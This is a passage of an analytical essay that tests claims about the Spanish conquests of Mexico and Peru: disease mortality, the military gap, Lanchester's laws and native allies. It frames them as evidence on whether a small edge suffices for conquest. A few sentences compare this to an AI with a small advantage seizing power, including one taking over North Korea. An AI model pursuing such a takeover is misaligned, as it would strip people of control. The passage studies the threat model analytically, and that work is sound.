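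The epidemic also killed Cortés's ally Maxixcatzin and several lords of Chalco, a group of towns that soon joined the Spaniards. Since most Spaniards were immune, Cortés gained a new role in choosing native leaders. He told the king in 1522 that many of these leaders were dying and that their people wanted him to appoint the successors. His word alone is weak evidence, because he needed to justify using royal authority that nobody had given him. But Díaz also described these appointments, and added that people came from distant places to ask for them. According to Virginia Tech's *Demographic Catastrophe*, Díaz wrote his history to correct a very flattering biography of Cortés, so he had less reason to exaggerate Cortés's standing.

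These appointments matter to the dispute because Kokotajlo had said he would concede if the histories showed that confusion caused by disease had opened people to proposals they would otherwise have dismissed. A town's request that a foreign captain choose its next ruler comes close to that kind of evidence. Cortés made his most important alliances without help from smallpox, but the epidemic then let him install rulers who owed him their position.

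### How many people died in 1520

Nobody counted the dead, and Brooks argued that the epidemic was "a mild attack of smallpox", like those in Europe at the time. In his view, later writers took the story of mass death from Motolinía, a Franciscan friar who had modelled it on the ten plagues of Egypt.

McCaa was at first somewhat sympathetic to this argument but ended up rejecting it. In August 1520, nearly four years before Motolinía reached Mexico, the judge who sailed with the fleet reported that smallpox had done great harm. Two of the chroniclers whom Brooks suspected of copying Motolinía tell three and five stories about smallpox, whereas Motolinía tells one. McCaa also found that the most extreme claim, that more than half the people died in most provinces, comes from a careless abridgement of Motolinía's work. In the fuller version, Motolinía wrote that half died in some provinces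 and a little less in others.

McCaa estimates that between a tenth and a half of the people died, perhaps near the middle of that range. He doesn't think anyone can be more precise. PBS's *How Smallpox Devastated the Aztecs* puts the loss in Tenochtitlan at 40% in one year, which is possible but much more precise than the sources support.

Brooks may have been right that European smallpox was mild. In July 2026 geneticists published the first ancient smallpox genomes from the Americas, recovered from two people buried in northern Chile. The New York Times (2026) reported that the virus was still losing genes when it infected them and may not have reached its later lethality until the 1700s.

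McCaa explains why a smallpox virus that was mild in Spain could still have devastated Mexico. Suppose children make up a third of each population, and smallpox infects only children in Spain but people of every age in Mexico. Even if it kills the same share of those it infects, the death rate for the whole population is three times as high in Mexico.

The lack of nursing raised the death rate further. McCaa cites an outbreak among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99. Of 421 infected people who accepted care, 24 died, or about 6%. In a settlement half the size that refused care, 163 people died, or about 74%. People who accepted care may have differed in other ways from those who refused it, but the gap is very large. In Tenochtitlan nearly everyone fell ill at the same time and nobody had seen the disease before, so few people could bring water or food.

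The historian Jones warns that the phrase "no immunity" conflates several explanations. Native Americans may have lacked resistant genes, lacked antibodies from childhood infections, or been weakened by the hunger and exhaustion that colonisation brought. Deaths from colonial hardship resulted from Spanish rule, so they can't explain how it began. The Spaniards hadn't yet imposed forced labour on central Mexico in 1520, so such hardship explains little of the first epidemic, though it explains more of the later ones.

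Tolls given in millions need another uncertain number, the population before the epidemic. Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002), in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, put the deaths of 1519–20 at 5 to 8 million. The lowest of the estimates that McCaa compares gives Mexico only 4.5 million people in 1519, fewer than Acuna-Soto and colleagues count as dead. The highest is 30 million. (These figures cover a larger area than the Aztec Empire.)

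The estimates differ so much because researchers work backwards from different records. Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah used the tribute that towns paid to estimate the number of taxpayers, and from that estimated a total population of 25.2 million. An error at any step affects the total. Ángel Rosenblat, who favoured the lowest figure, relied on counts that a royal chronicler had compiled by about 1570 and assumed that the population had not fallen far before then. If Cook and Borah's total is right, 5 to 8 million deaths would be 20–32% of the population, which is close to the middle of McCaa's range.

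### The later epidemics

The figure of 90% or more that Barnett used covers the whole sixteenth century. Apart from Rosenblat, the scholars in McCaa's survey agree that central Mexico lost more than half its people between 1519 and 1595. The loss was probably over 75%, and it passed 90% in some regions, such as the tropical lowlands. Most of the loss came after the conquest.

Two later epidemics, both of which the Nahua called cocoliztli (pestilence), caused much of the death toll. According to *500 years later, scientists finger germ behind Mexican 'pestilence'* (2018), victims of the 1545 outbreak ran high fevers, bled from the eyes, mouth and nose, and usually died within three or four days. Up to 15 million people died in five years, an estimated 80% of the population. Another outbreak from 1576 to 1578 killed half of those who remained.

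In a population of 100, ignoring births and other causes of death, these figures mean that smallpox kills 30 people in 1520, leaving 70. The epidemic of 1545 leaves 14, and the one of 1576 leaves 7. Only the first 30 of the 93 deaths came before Tenochtitlan fell. The other 63 came at least 24 years later, under Spanish rule. These later deaths may help explain why that rule lasted, but they can't explain how Cortés took the city.

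It isn't even certain that Europeans brought the disease of 1545. Vågene, Herbig and colleagues (2018) extracted DNA from the teeth of 29 skeletons at Teposcolula-Yucundaa, a town in southern Mexico, and compared it with 6,247 bacterial genomes. Of the skeletons, 24 came from a cemetery that historians link to the 1545 epidemic, and five came from older graves. Ten of the 24 carried *Salmonella enterica* Paratyphi C, which causes a fever similar to typhoid, and none of the five did.

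Vågene and colleagues called the bacterium a strong candidate but didn't claim that it caused the epidemic. Five older skeletons are too few to show that it was absent before the Spaniards came. The method also couldn't detect RNA viruses, which include all the viruses known to cause haemorrhagic fevers. Acuna-Soto and colleagues blame a haemorrhagic fever native to Mexico, spread by rodents and made worse by severe drought. If they are right, the deadliest epidemics of the century weren't Old World diseases.

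Later genetic work has strengthened the link between the bacterium and Europe, but it hasn't established what caused the deaths. Researchers found the same lineage in a soldier who took part in the 1652 siege of Barcelona (*Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona*). *Genome-Wide Selection Scans in Mexican Indigenous Populations* describes possible signs of natural selection in northern Mexico on two genes that help the body fight *Salmonella*, although other infections could have left similar traces. Blevins, Ávila-Arcos and colleagues still judged the evidence on cocoliztli inconclusive in their December 2025 review, *Ancient DNA insights into pathogens and their hosts*. They put the deaths from the two outbreaks at 5 to 10 million, while Acuna-Soto and colleagues give 7 to 17 million.

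### Whether smallpox killed Huayna Capac

In Peru the order of events seems to favour Barnett. Disease appears to have struck before Pizarro invaded, and to have helped bring about the civil war. But the evidence that the disease was smallpox is much weaker than in Mexico. The Incas had no alphabetic writing, and most of their knotted-cord records are lost.

*Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) calls the documentary evidence for smallpox in the region before 1558 "thin and contradictory". It consists mostly of brief remarks in chronicles, few of which state plainly that Huayna Capac died of smallpox. Garcilaso de la Vega wrote that Huayna Capac developed chills and fevers after bathing in a lake. In defence of the disease theory, *Ao germe o que é do germe* (Martínez Castilla, 2020) quotes a chronicle that names measles and smallpox together.

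The Chilean genomes came from a woman in her early thirties and a man of about 18 to 20, two of the 13 people whose remains researchers tested at an Inca-period cemetery. Their virus belonged to an extinct branch that had split from a European line around 1296, so it must have come from the Old World. Live Science's *500-year-old Inca mummies prove that European colonists brought devastating smallpox* dates the two people to between 1492 and 1631. They could have died before Pizarro landed or nearly a century after, so the genomes don't show whether smallpox arrived before he did.

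Archaeologists have also identified few remains of the epidemics' victims. In CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA*, Khrystyne Tschinkel, who studies ancient skeletons, calls this odd given the number of deaths. She had earlier found marks suggestive of smallpox on the bones of two sixteenth-century toddlers in Peru. The archaeologist Alan Covey told CIDRAP that census data from the 1570s show the population falling by about half in roughly 30 years. We can't tell from those figures how many people had died by 1532.

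Barnett's argument would work equally well if the disease was measles or another imported infection rather than smallpox. The deaths of Huayna Capac and his heir so close together do suggest a contagious disease. But if Huayna Capac died of an ordinary fever, the civil war was a succession crisis like those any monarchy can suffer, and the Spaniards' luck was of a much more common kind.

Whatever killed Huayna Capac, the Inca state was still working when Pizarro arrived about five years later. Atahualpa's subjects kept obeying him after Pizarro captured him, which let Pizarro exploit the existing chain of command. Four years later, Manco Inca could still raise an army large enough to besiege Cusco.

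### The 90% argument

Kokotajlo's main reply to Barnett was that even enormous losses would have left the empires far larger than the forces attacking them. If an empire's people outnumber the invaders 10,000 to 1 and nine tenths of the empire's people die, the survivors still outnumber the invaders 1,000 to 1. The invaders' victory still needed explaining, and Kokotajlo thought technology and experience explained most of it. At most, he wrote, he would have to add the caveat about times of chaos and speak of a region 1,000 times the size of the force, not 10,000.

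Barnett answered that a society which has lost nine tenths of its people hardly counts as a civilisation any more, because its leaders are dead, its fields go untended, and nobody knows whose orders to follow. A commenter suggested that the two men disagreed about how power falls with population. On this reading, Kokotajlo thought that losing 90% of the people meant losing about 90% of the power, while Barnett thought it meant losing perhaps 99.9% or more. The table shows how much this difference matters, starting from a ratio of 10,000 to 1.

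| Share of strength lost | Advantage left | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7,000 to 1 | the middle of McCaa's range for 1520 |
| 50% | 5,000 to 1 | Kokotajlo's later guess at the losses by the time of the conquest |
| 90% | 1,000 to 1 | the loss that Barnett and Kokotajlo argued about |
| 99.9% | 10 to 1 | the commenter's reading of Barnett |

Kokotajlo's arithmetic is sound, and the better mortality figures strengthen it. If 30% of the people died in 1520, the fall in numbers explains almost none of the outcome. For Aztec strength to have fallen tenfold, nearly all of the loss would have to come from a collapse of command, and the siege of Tenochtitlan shows that command in the city didn't collapse.

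But the ratio of 10,000 to 1 is misleading for both of them, since the Spaniards never fought the whole population alone. They fought with native allies, and an epidemic that hits both sides equally does little to decide a war. Suppose each side has 100,000 native warriors, one side also has 1,000 Spaniards, and smallpox kills 30% of the warriors on both sides. The armies are now 70,000 and 71,000, almost as evenly matched as before, and the Spaniards have gone from about 1% of their coalition to 1.4%.

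Smallpox could therefore have been decisive only if it hurt the Mexica more than their enemies. There are some reasons to think it did. Tenochtitlan was crowded, and its empire depended on a ruler whom other towns feared. The Tlaxcalans also lost leaders, but the commanders of their Spanish allies didn't fall ill. The Tlaxcalans may also have had better nursing, because the Spaniards knew how to care for smallpox patients, although McCaa says nobody knows whether the Spaniards nursed their allies. These differences could have decided a close contest, but they are far from enough to support Barnett's claim that disease was the main cause and that Spanish advantages hardly mattered.

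Barnett's objection about the civil war was better. Kokotajlo imagined empires that were 90% smaller and free of disease but still in a civil war, and Barnett asked why the example should keep the war if the epidemic had started it. Kokotajlo replied by repeating his point that civil wars are common.

### What would decide the question

The same commenter proposed a survey of how much power states have kept after losing 90% of their people. Kokotajlo tentatively agreed that it might settle the matter, but pointed out that such losses are very rare and power is hard to measure. A state that suddenly became ten times weaker would also probably be conquered by a neighbour even if its government still worked.

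A comparison within Mexico would be more useful. Native annals name many of the rulers who died in 1520. Historians could check which towns lost their rulers and when each town sided with Cortés. If towns changed sides mostly after smallpox killed their lords, Barnett's view would gain a lot of support, but if towns that kept their rulers joined just as readily, old grievances against Tenochtitlan would look more important. As a simpler first step, McCaa suggested going through all the Nahuatl annals and counting how many mention smallpox in 1520.

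Kokotajlo also proposed looking at the Black Death. *500 years later* estimates that it killed about 25 million people in western Europe in the fourteenth century, around half the population and probably a higher share than Mexico lost in 1520. Before reading up on it, Kokotajlo predicted that small groups of outsiders had mostly not taken over European states in the turmoil, and he was right. England and France, for example, were back at war within a decade. States can evidently lose half their people and still collect taxes and raise armies.

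European states survived the plague, which counts against the idea that mass death on the scale of 1520 is enough to destroy a state. It is weaker evidence about what happens when one side is immune, because the plague killed Europeans and their neighbours alike and left no healthy foreign army ready to invade. A closer match for Mexico would be a plague that spared only the soldiers of one invading power, which never happened in medieval Europe.

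Barnett preferred to compare the Americas with tropical Africa. Europeans failed to conquer most of it until the late nineteenth century, even though, he argued, many African societies had military technology no better than that of the Aztecs and Incas. Africans had long lived with Old World diseases, so European germs didn't make conquest easier. Malaria killed Europeans who tried to move inland, until quinine gave them some protection.

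Kokotajlo thought this example helped his argument. If Europeans had stayed healthy in Africa and still failed, their advantages in weapons and experience would have been too small to conquer it, and the American victories would look more like flukes. Since disease kept them out, we can learn little from their failure about how large those advantages were. He is right, but he still has no case in which a small advantage was enough to conquer a large inland state that disease hadn't affected. The Portuguese won in the Indian Ocean without an epidemic, but they captured ports rather than an inland empire.

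## The view that the military gap in the Americas was very large

Kokotajlo and Barnett disagreed about disease, but both treated the Spaniards' advantage in weapons as modest. Some historians think it was enormous. If those historians are right, a much stronger force won in Mexico and Peru, so these conquests are not evidence that a small advantage is enough.

The military historian Bret Devereaux puts this view most bluntly. In ACOUP's *Collections* (2021), a series of blog posts about a strategy game, he wrote that Native American armies were "thousands of years behind" those of farming societies in the Old World. He had in mind horses, steel and infantry that could hold a close formation, more than guns. He thinks a Roman or Han Chinese army of fifteen centuries earlier would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. He cites John Guilmartin's essay on the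 conquest of Peru, *The Cutting Edge* (1991), and a later one by Wayne Lee on North America, and says both found that very old technologies such as pikes, horses and metal axes often changed warfare more than guns did.

Camilla Townsend, a historian of early Mexico, reached a similar conclusion in *Burying the White Gods* (2003). She argued that there is little evidence for the famous story that the Mexica took Cortés for a god, and that technology explains the conquest instead. She included ships, navigation instruments and printed books as well as weapons. She insisted that the gap arose because Eurasians had farmed protein-rich crops for longer, which gave them more time to develop tools, and not because they were more intelligent.

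Townsend thinks the Spaniards came close to destruction more than once, but also that they, or some expedition soon after them, were bound to win. Devereaux likewise thinks that whichever Old World society first got an army across the ocean was very likely to conquer the Americas. Townsend and Devereaux are making claims about which side of the Atlantic would win in the end, while Kokotajlo's claim is about how small a force could do it. Europe's eventual victory could have been close to certain even if Cortés was lucky to win with about 500 men.

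### What the weapons did

The Mexica fought hand to hand mainly with wooden clubs and spears edged with obsidian, a volcanic glass. Obsidian takes a sharper edge than steel, but it is brittle and often broke on armour. The Incas had slings, bronze axes, and clubs with stone or metal heads. Steel cut through anything these soldiers wore, and it was tough enough for a long, thin blade. Lakeman argues that such blades let the Spaniards thrust, while their opponents had to swing. Thrusting reaches further and leaves the attacker less exposed.

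Armour mattered because it left men wounded who would otherwise have died, and the wounded could often fight again the next day. Bernal Díaz repeatedly described showers of missiles that wounded nearly everyone and killed nobody. In Peru every soldier had at least chain mail and a helmet, according to Lakeman, but the helmets usually left the lower face bare, and a sling stone could break a man's jaw.

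Kokotajlo's best evidence for a small gap is that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for the quilted cotton that the Mexica wore. This shows that metal armour added little against native arrows and obsidian weapons, but the Mexica wore the same cotton against steel. Townsend says that crossbow bolts and bullets also went straight through it. The Spaniards would therefore have kept most of their advantage even if both sides had worn identical armour.

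Horses probably made the largest difference. A rider with a twelve-foot lance could break into a crowd, kill and get away before anyone caught him, and he could ride down people who fled. Townsend writes that three horses could turn a desperate situation into a rout. Between battles, horsemen could scout, carry messages, or surprise a village and bring back food. Infantry can stop a charge by standing close together behind long spears, but only if the men trust one another not to run. Atahualpa's army had very long spears but no practice against horses.

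Guns and crossbows mattered less than their reputation suggests, mostly because there were few of them. Pizarro had fewer than a dozen harquebuses, heavy early guns that fired perhaps twice a minute. A native archer could shoot about six times as fast. The guns did most harm when opponents bunched together, since a single ball could pass through several people.

Close formation made the other weapons more effective. Enemies can attack a lone soldier from every side, but a soldier in a tight line has to fight only the few people in front of him. However large the opposing army is, most of it can't fight at the same time.

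### Causeways and brigantines

Townsend writes that the Spaniards were "nearly invincible" on open ground. Cortés reported that in the new campaign he began after retreating from Tenochtitlan, he fought for several weeks before losing a man. He was writing to impress the king, so his figures deserve some doubt. But Nahua writers also blamed Spanish weapons for their people's defeats. In the fullest Nahua account of the war, the word for metal or iron appears more often than any other.

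Cortés lost about a fifth of his men fighting the Tlaxcalans in 1519, which showed that the Spaniards were not quite invincible even in open battle. Kokotajlo concluded from his reading that a city-state willing to keep attacking for several days could have wiped out the expedition.

The Spaniards were in much more danger where they couldn't manoeuvre. When they fled Tenochtitlan, they were strung out along narrow causeways with no room to form a line or gallop, while Mexica in canoes attacked from both sides. Townsend estimates that they lost 400 to 600 men, along with at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans. At least two ambushes in gorges each killed more than forty Spaniards. These losses suggest that the gap was not so large that the weaker side could do nothing about it.

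Cortés dealt with the lake by building ships. Soon after the Spaniards first entered the city, his shipbuilder had made four brigantines, small vessels with sails and oars, in case they needed to escape. For the siege of 1521 Cortés had thirteen brigantines. They carried guns and crossbowmen, ran down canoes, protected the men on the causeways and helped cut the city off from food. On open water they gave the Spaniards much of the advantage that horses gave them on a plain. Cortés called the brigantines the key to the war.

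The army that took Tenochtitlan was also much better equipped than the one that first marched on it. Cortés had gone inland with 15 horses, but at a muster in April 1521 he counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and harquebusiers, some 700 other foot soldiers and 18 cannon. Seven ships had arrived in mid-1520 and three more early in 1521. Townsend thinks this connection to the sea mattered more than any weapon the Spaniards had brought.

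The military advantage Cortés had in 1519 was enough to get him into Tenochtitlan, but he was nearly killed there. He later won with a larger advantage, which he owed partly to merchants and shipyards overseas. This makes him hard to compare with an AI that starts with a small advantage and nothing else.

### Cajamarca, step by step

At Cajamarca, 168 men defeated an emperor with tens of thousands of soldiers and lost nobody. Eyewitnesses described something much stranger than a battle, although the result looks like the clearest proof of an enormous military gap.

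On the way there, the Spaniards climbed through passes so steep that their horses could barely keep to the path. Hernando Pizarro admitted about a year later, in *Letter to the Royal Audience of Santo Domingo*, that the Incas could easily have stopped them there. Francisco Pizarro's young relative Pedro thought that a third of Atahualpa's troops could have killed nearly all of them. But Atahualpa let them come. According to Pedro's *Relation of the Discovery and Conquest of the Kingdoms of Peru*, an Inca scout had counted about 190 men and reported that they were robbers who would run at the sight of an army. Atahualpa sent 20,000 soldiers with ropes to wait behind the Spaniards and tie them up when they fled.

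On 15 November 1532 Hernando de Soto and Hernando Pizarro rode to Atahualpa's camp with about 35 horsemen and invited him into the town. Some of his men shrank from the horses, and he had them executed. The visit doesn't seem to have changed his opinion of the Spaniards. He later said one of his captains had told him that the Spaniards unsaddled their horses at night and that 200 men could beat them all.

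The next day Francisco Pizarro hid his men in long halls around the town square. The halls had many wide doors, so the cavalry could ride straight out. The Spaniards tied bells to the horses to make more noise. Pedro de Candia waited in a small fort with the artillery and some trumpeters. The Spaniards were terrified, and Pedro Pizarro had heard that many wet themselves without noticing.

Atahualpa stopped outside the town late in the afternoon and wanted to camp there until morning. Pizarro sent a message begging him to come to supper. Atahualpa left his armed troops behind and entered the square with 5,000 or 6,000 followers. According to Hernando Pizarro, they were unarmed except for small darts and slings hidden under their shirts.

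No Spaniard was in sight until the friar Vicente de Valverde came out with an interpreter and a religious book. Atahualpa threw the book down and demanded that the Spaniards return everything they had taken on their march. Valverde went back to Pizarro, who gave the signal. Candia fired, the trumpets sounded, and the cavalry rode out into the crowd.

The panicked crowd couldn't get through the gates quickly enough and pushed over part of the wall around the square. Pizarro headed for the litter. His men killed the nobles carrying it, but others kept stepping in to hold it up until several Spaniards tipped it over and dragged Atahualpa out. Pizarro's only injury was a cut to the hand from one of his own men, who had tried to stab Atahualpa. The cavalry chased the survivors to where the armed troops were waiting, but these troops didn't fight either. Hernando Pizarro thought this was because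 night had fallen.

Nobody knows how many people died. Francisco Xérez, Pizarro's secretary, was there and put the dead at 2,000 in a fight of about half an hour. His account was the most influential of the early ones, according to Brown University's *Francisco Xérez, Verdadera relación de la conquista del Perú*. Lakeman, following a modern popular history, gives 6,000 to 7,000 dead in two hours. Xérez's figure works out to about 12 deaths for each Spaniard, presumably including some people who were crushed. Lakeman's works out to about 40 and exceeds Hernando Pizarro's count of everyone who entered the square, so it could be right only if the cavalry killed a great many more people outside the town.

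Steel and horses made the killing at Cajamarca quick, but the Spaniards would have had an advantage over an unarmed crowd in a walled square with almost any weapons. Cajamarca is better evidence of what surprise can do, and of how badly a ruler can misjudge strangers, than of a large military gap. The siege of Cusco tested the two sides' weapons much more directly.

### Cusco and the mountain passes, 1536

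By 1536 the Incas had been watching the Spaniards fight for more than three years. Manco Inca gathered an army in the hills around Cusco. Pedro Pizarro, who was in the city, put its size at 200,000, a figure he got from native informants. That is probably far too high, but the besiegers certainly outnumbered the Spaniards many times over. Fewer than 200 Spaniards were in the city, and 70 or 80 horsemen among them did most of the fighting.

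The Incas began by burning the city. They heated stones, wrapped them in cotton and slung them onto the thatched roofs. They built palisades across the streets to keep the horses in and took the high ground above the main square, where they could sling stones at the Spaniards. At night the Spanish infantry went out with a few dozen native allies to pull down the palisades and break up the terraces, so that the cavalry could charge in the morning.

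According to Pedro Pizarro, an Inca warrior was a better fighter than a Spanish foot soldier. The Inca would sling a stone from a distance and move away before the Spaniard could reach him. The foot soldiers were in poor condition, which may explain part of this, and Pedro Pizarro himself belonged to the cavalry. Still, his account counts against Devereaux's claim that steel, horses or disciplined formations would each have been enough without the others, because steel didn't help much against opponents who stayed out of reach.

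The Spaniards survived by storming Sacsayhuamán, the fortress above the city. During the assault, a stone to the head killed Juan Pizarro, one of Francisco's brothers. The Spaniards then held the city but couldn't drive the besiegers away for good. The siege lasted until 1537, when Diego de Almagro returned from Chile with a Spanish army. By then, many of Manco's soldiers had gone home to tend their fields.

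Meanwhile Francisco Pizarro had sent several columns from Lima to relieve the city. Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui let them enter narrow gorges, blocked the way out and rolled boulders down on them. He destroyed one column after another and killed well over a hundred Spaniards, many of them horsemen. Then he marched down to the coast and attacked Lima, which stands on a plain. The Spanish cavalry charged, killed him and many of his captains, and broke the attack.

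Within a few months, the same general wiped out Spanish cavalry in the mountains and then lost to it on flat ground, although the two sides' weapons had hardly changed. The Spanish advantage depended so heavily on terrain that no single number can describe it.

### Lanchester's laws

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published two simple models of how armies wear each other down. We can use them to estimate how large an advantage a small force would need.

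The linear law treats a battle as a series of duels, in which only the people at the front can strike. If each Spaniard disables E opponents on average before one of them disables him, then 100 Spaniards can disable 100 × E opponents. They need an E of 20 to fight a force 20 times their size to a draw.

The square law applies when everyone on each side can attack anyone on the other. Suppose there are A Spaniards and B opponents, each Spaniard disables opponents at rate a, and each opponent disables Spaniards at rate b. The opponents then lose a × A men per minute and the Spaniards lose b × B, so aA² − bB² stays constant and the sides are evenly matched when aA² = bB². If B is 20 times A, each Spaniard has to be 400 times as effective as each opponent. This is because the larger side strikes 20 times as many blows, and each man it disables is 20 times as large a share of the smaller force.

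| Numbers | Effectiveness needed, linear law | Effectiveness needed, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 33 to 1 (about 5,500 people against 168 at Cajamarca) | 33 times | about 1,070 times |
| 1,000 to 1 (Pedro Pizarro's figures for Cusco) | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Armour that stops 19 blows out of 20 would by itself make a man 20 times as effective. To be 400 times as effective, he would also have to kill 20 times as fast. That level of protection seems possible with sixteenth-century equipment, but that rate of killing is much harder to believe for ordinary foot soldiers. The figure of a million for Cusco is absurd, so either the besiegers were far fewer than 200,000 or most of them could never attack at the same time, and probably both.

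Hand-to-hand fighting is closer to the linear law, while slings and arrows bring a battle closer to the square law, because many people can aim at the same target. Holding a close formation in armour helped the Spaniards keep a fight near the linear law, where being outnumbered matters least. The narrow causeways of Tenochtitlan might have helped in the same way, but the Mexica could attack from canoes along the whole length of the Spanish column.

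Neither law fits Cajamarca, because both assume that the two sides are trying to kill each other, and Atahualpa's followers hardly fought back. If b is close to zero, both laws imply that 168 men could have beaten a crowd of any size, so we can't judge how good their weapons were from their victory.

The laws also don't account for fear. Real armies usually run long before they are destroyed, which can greatly reduce the advantage a small force needs. Suppose 100 Spaniards face 2,000 opponents who will flee after losing 10% of their number, while the Spaniards have nowhere to go and will fight until they have lost half of theirs. The Spaniards then win if they disable 200 people before losing 50, so under the linear law each of them has to be only 4 times as effective as an opponent, not 20. This supports Kokotajlo's side of the argument, because a fairly modest advantage can defeat a huge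 army that breaks easily. But this effect depends on the larger side not knowing how close it is to winning, and armies get better at judging that with experience.

### How the Mexica and the Incas adapted

The Mexica learned quickly. Townsend writes that they used captured lances against the Spaniards and made extra-long spears to bring down horses. Their canoemen learned to zigzag so that gunners couldn't aim at them, and they once lured two brigantines into shallow water and captured them. They drove stakes into the lake bed and dug pits to trap horses.

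The Mexica had less success with more complicated weapons. At one point captured crossbowmen either shot for them or taught them to shoot, and the bolts missed. The Mexica also captured a cannon but had no powder or shot for it, so they sank it in the lake to stop the Spaniards from getting it back.

The Incas had more time to develop countermeasures and took them further. They used pits too, and threw cords weighted with stones to tangle the horses' legs. When Hernando Pizarro attacked Manco's stronghold at Ollantaytambo during the siege of Cusco, the defenders forced the Spaniards to retreat. They diverted a river to flood the plain beneath his cavalry, and some fought with captured Spanish weapons while Manco directed them from a captured horse.

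One reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested that the Aztecs and Incas adapted their strategy too slowly. In this reader's view, they were used to winning open battles, but only sieges and irregular warfare could have worked against cavalry. Later Inca history gives this idea some support, since Manco's mountain state at Vilcabamba lasted until 1572.

Townsend argues that by the time Cortés approached the capital, Moctezuma knew that the Spaniards won battles in the field. He could perhaps have crushed them with numbers, but his losses would have been immense, and subject peoples who saw the Mexica struggling outside their own city might have rebelled. If she is right, the Spaniards didn't need to be able to destroy the Mexica army, only to make defeating them too damaging for Moctezuma.

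The Mexica and the Incas were only partly near-peers of the Spanish. They learned and fought back, but they could get Spanish equipment only by capturing it, because they could not make steel or gunpowder or breed enough horses before the wars were decided.

### How to measure an edge

When a critic pressed Kokotajlo about obsidian and steel, he accepted that Spanish technology had been much better, judged by results, but said he had meant that it would not have looked much better on paper. Both armies were mostly men on foot with shields. The Spaniards had some cannon and horses, but nothing like machine guns or helicopters. He compared this to an AI that takes over North Korea and builds somewhat better drones and rockets. Its army would look much like any other, so people would expect the United States and China to crush it, but they might be badly wrong.

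The reply argues that the advantage only looked small beforehand, whereas his post argued that it was small and still enough. The newer argument is easier to defend, and Atahualpa, who thought 200 men could deal with the Spaniards, is a good example of it. But it is a warning that people may fail to recognise a large advantage in time, and gives no reason to think that an AI whose advantage really was small would win.

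It is also doubtful that the Spaniards' advantage looked small, even on paper. Cavalry did most of the fighting at Cusco, though Kokotajlo played down the importance of horses. Moctezuma had reports from every stage of Cortés's march, and by the time the Spaniards reached his city he seems to have understood the danger quite well.

Devereaux's way of measuring the gap has a different weakness. "Thousands of years behind" is a measure of the age of inventions, which is a poor guide to their power. An army with muskets from 1850 would have had little hope in the open against one with machine guns from 1900, only fifty years newer. Conversely, the Mexica had no iron, but they still killed hundreds of Spaniards in one night.

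Two other measures are more useful. The first is how many people each side loses on a given terrain. The Spanish advantage in losses was enormous on a plain but could disappear in a gorge. The second is how long the other side needs to develop countermeasures, compared with how long the war lasts. The Mexica developed partial countermeasures within months, but they would have needed decades to raise herds of horses or start making steel, and Tenochtitlan fell 28 months after Cortés landed.

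By both measures, the gap was too large to say that the Spanish won in Mexico and Peru with only a small edge in weapons, but it was not overwhelming. A few hundred Spaniards could win almost any battle in the open, but they couldn't hold a hostile city or cross the mountains safely on their own, and most of the fighters on their side at Tenochtitlan were native warriors.

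## The view that local allies did the conquering

Native warriors made up nearly all of the army that took Tenochtitlan, so some historians think it is misleading to call the city's fall a Spanish conquest. In their view, the peoples of Mexico and Peru used the Spaniards to win wars of their own, and the Spaniards then claimed the credit in their reports to the king.

Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) argues that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Matthew and Oudijk's *Indian Conquistadors* (2007) brings together research on native petitions and paintings, and concludes that many peoples besides the Tlaxcalans sent warriors. For Peru, Waldemar Espinoza Soriano argued in 1973 that peoples conquered by the Incas brought down the empire by joining the Spaniards to win back their independence. Gonzalo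 Lamana's *Domination without Dominance* (2008) adds that the Spaniards depended on Inca partners for years after Cajamarca, and that Spanish writers later played this down.

None of this by itself refutes the small-edge argument. Kokotajlo says that 98% of Cortés's army was native even while he was fighting the Aztecs, and he thinks takeovers normally work by recruiting allies. The disagreement is about who was using whom, and so about whether Cortés or his allies were in charge of the coalition in 1521.

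### Why Tlaxcala fought and then made peace

By 1519 Tlaxcala had been at war with the Aztecs for nearly sixty years and was losing. According to an article on HistoryNet, a history website, the Aztecs could have conquered it but didn't think it worth the effort. A well-supplied Aztec army took one porter for every two soldiers, which gave all three food for eight days. That was enough for three days' march out, a day of fighting, a day of rest and three days back. At 12 miles a day, the army could strike only 36 miles from its last supplies. A single city-state couldn't survive such an attack, but the Tlaxcalans could retreat into their own territory, where the Aztecs had nothing to eat. The Aztecs therefore surrounded Tlaxcala and removed its allies one by one. The article's guess is that Tlaxcala had perhaps twenty years left.

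Cortés approached Tlaxcala with hundreds of Totonac warriors and porters, whose towns paid tribute to the Aztecs, so he was not obviously a friend. The Tlaxcalans put a small armed party in his path. Hassig suggests in *Xicotencatl* that they wanted to see whether the strangers would approach peacefully. Spanish horsemen chased the party, and Cortés's main force then ran into an ambush by about 3,000 warriors.

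After several more battles Cortés had about 250 Spaniards left, not all of them fit to fight, and ten wounded horses. He was also short of ammunition. HistoryNet's article assumes that 100 of his porters carried only ammunition, at 50 pounds each, for a total of 5,000 pounds. Firing all the crossbows, guns and light cannon would have used 400 to 700 pounds an hour, so the supply would have lasted 7 to 12 hours. The Tlaxcalans could have destroyed the expedition by surrounding it and waiting.

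Tlaxcala's rulers made peace with the Spaniards partly because of a rivalry among themselves. Each of Tlaxcala's four provinces had its own king. The two strongest were Maxixcatzin, whose province had the main market, and Xicotencatl the Elder, whose son commanded the army. A victory over the Spaniards would have strengthened the son, Xicotencatl the Younger, so Maxixcatzin had reason to want the war to end. As losses mounted, the rulers ordered a ceasefire. According to Bernal Díaz, they had to send the order four times. The younger Xicotencatl gave in only after one province and an allied city withdrew their troops.

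The Tlaxcalans had also seen how useful the Spaniards could be in battle. In Mexican battles, each side tried to keep an unbroken front line, and the larger army usually won because it could stretch its line around the other's flank. Spanish cannon, guns and crossbows tore holes in the enemy line. The Spaniards were too few to exploit the holes, but thousands of Tlaxcalans could pour through them. On this account, the Tlaxcalans recruited the Spaniards as shock troops. They later dressed a few of them as native warriors and hid them in the Tlaxcalan ranks until the Aztecs had committed to an attack.

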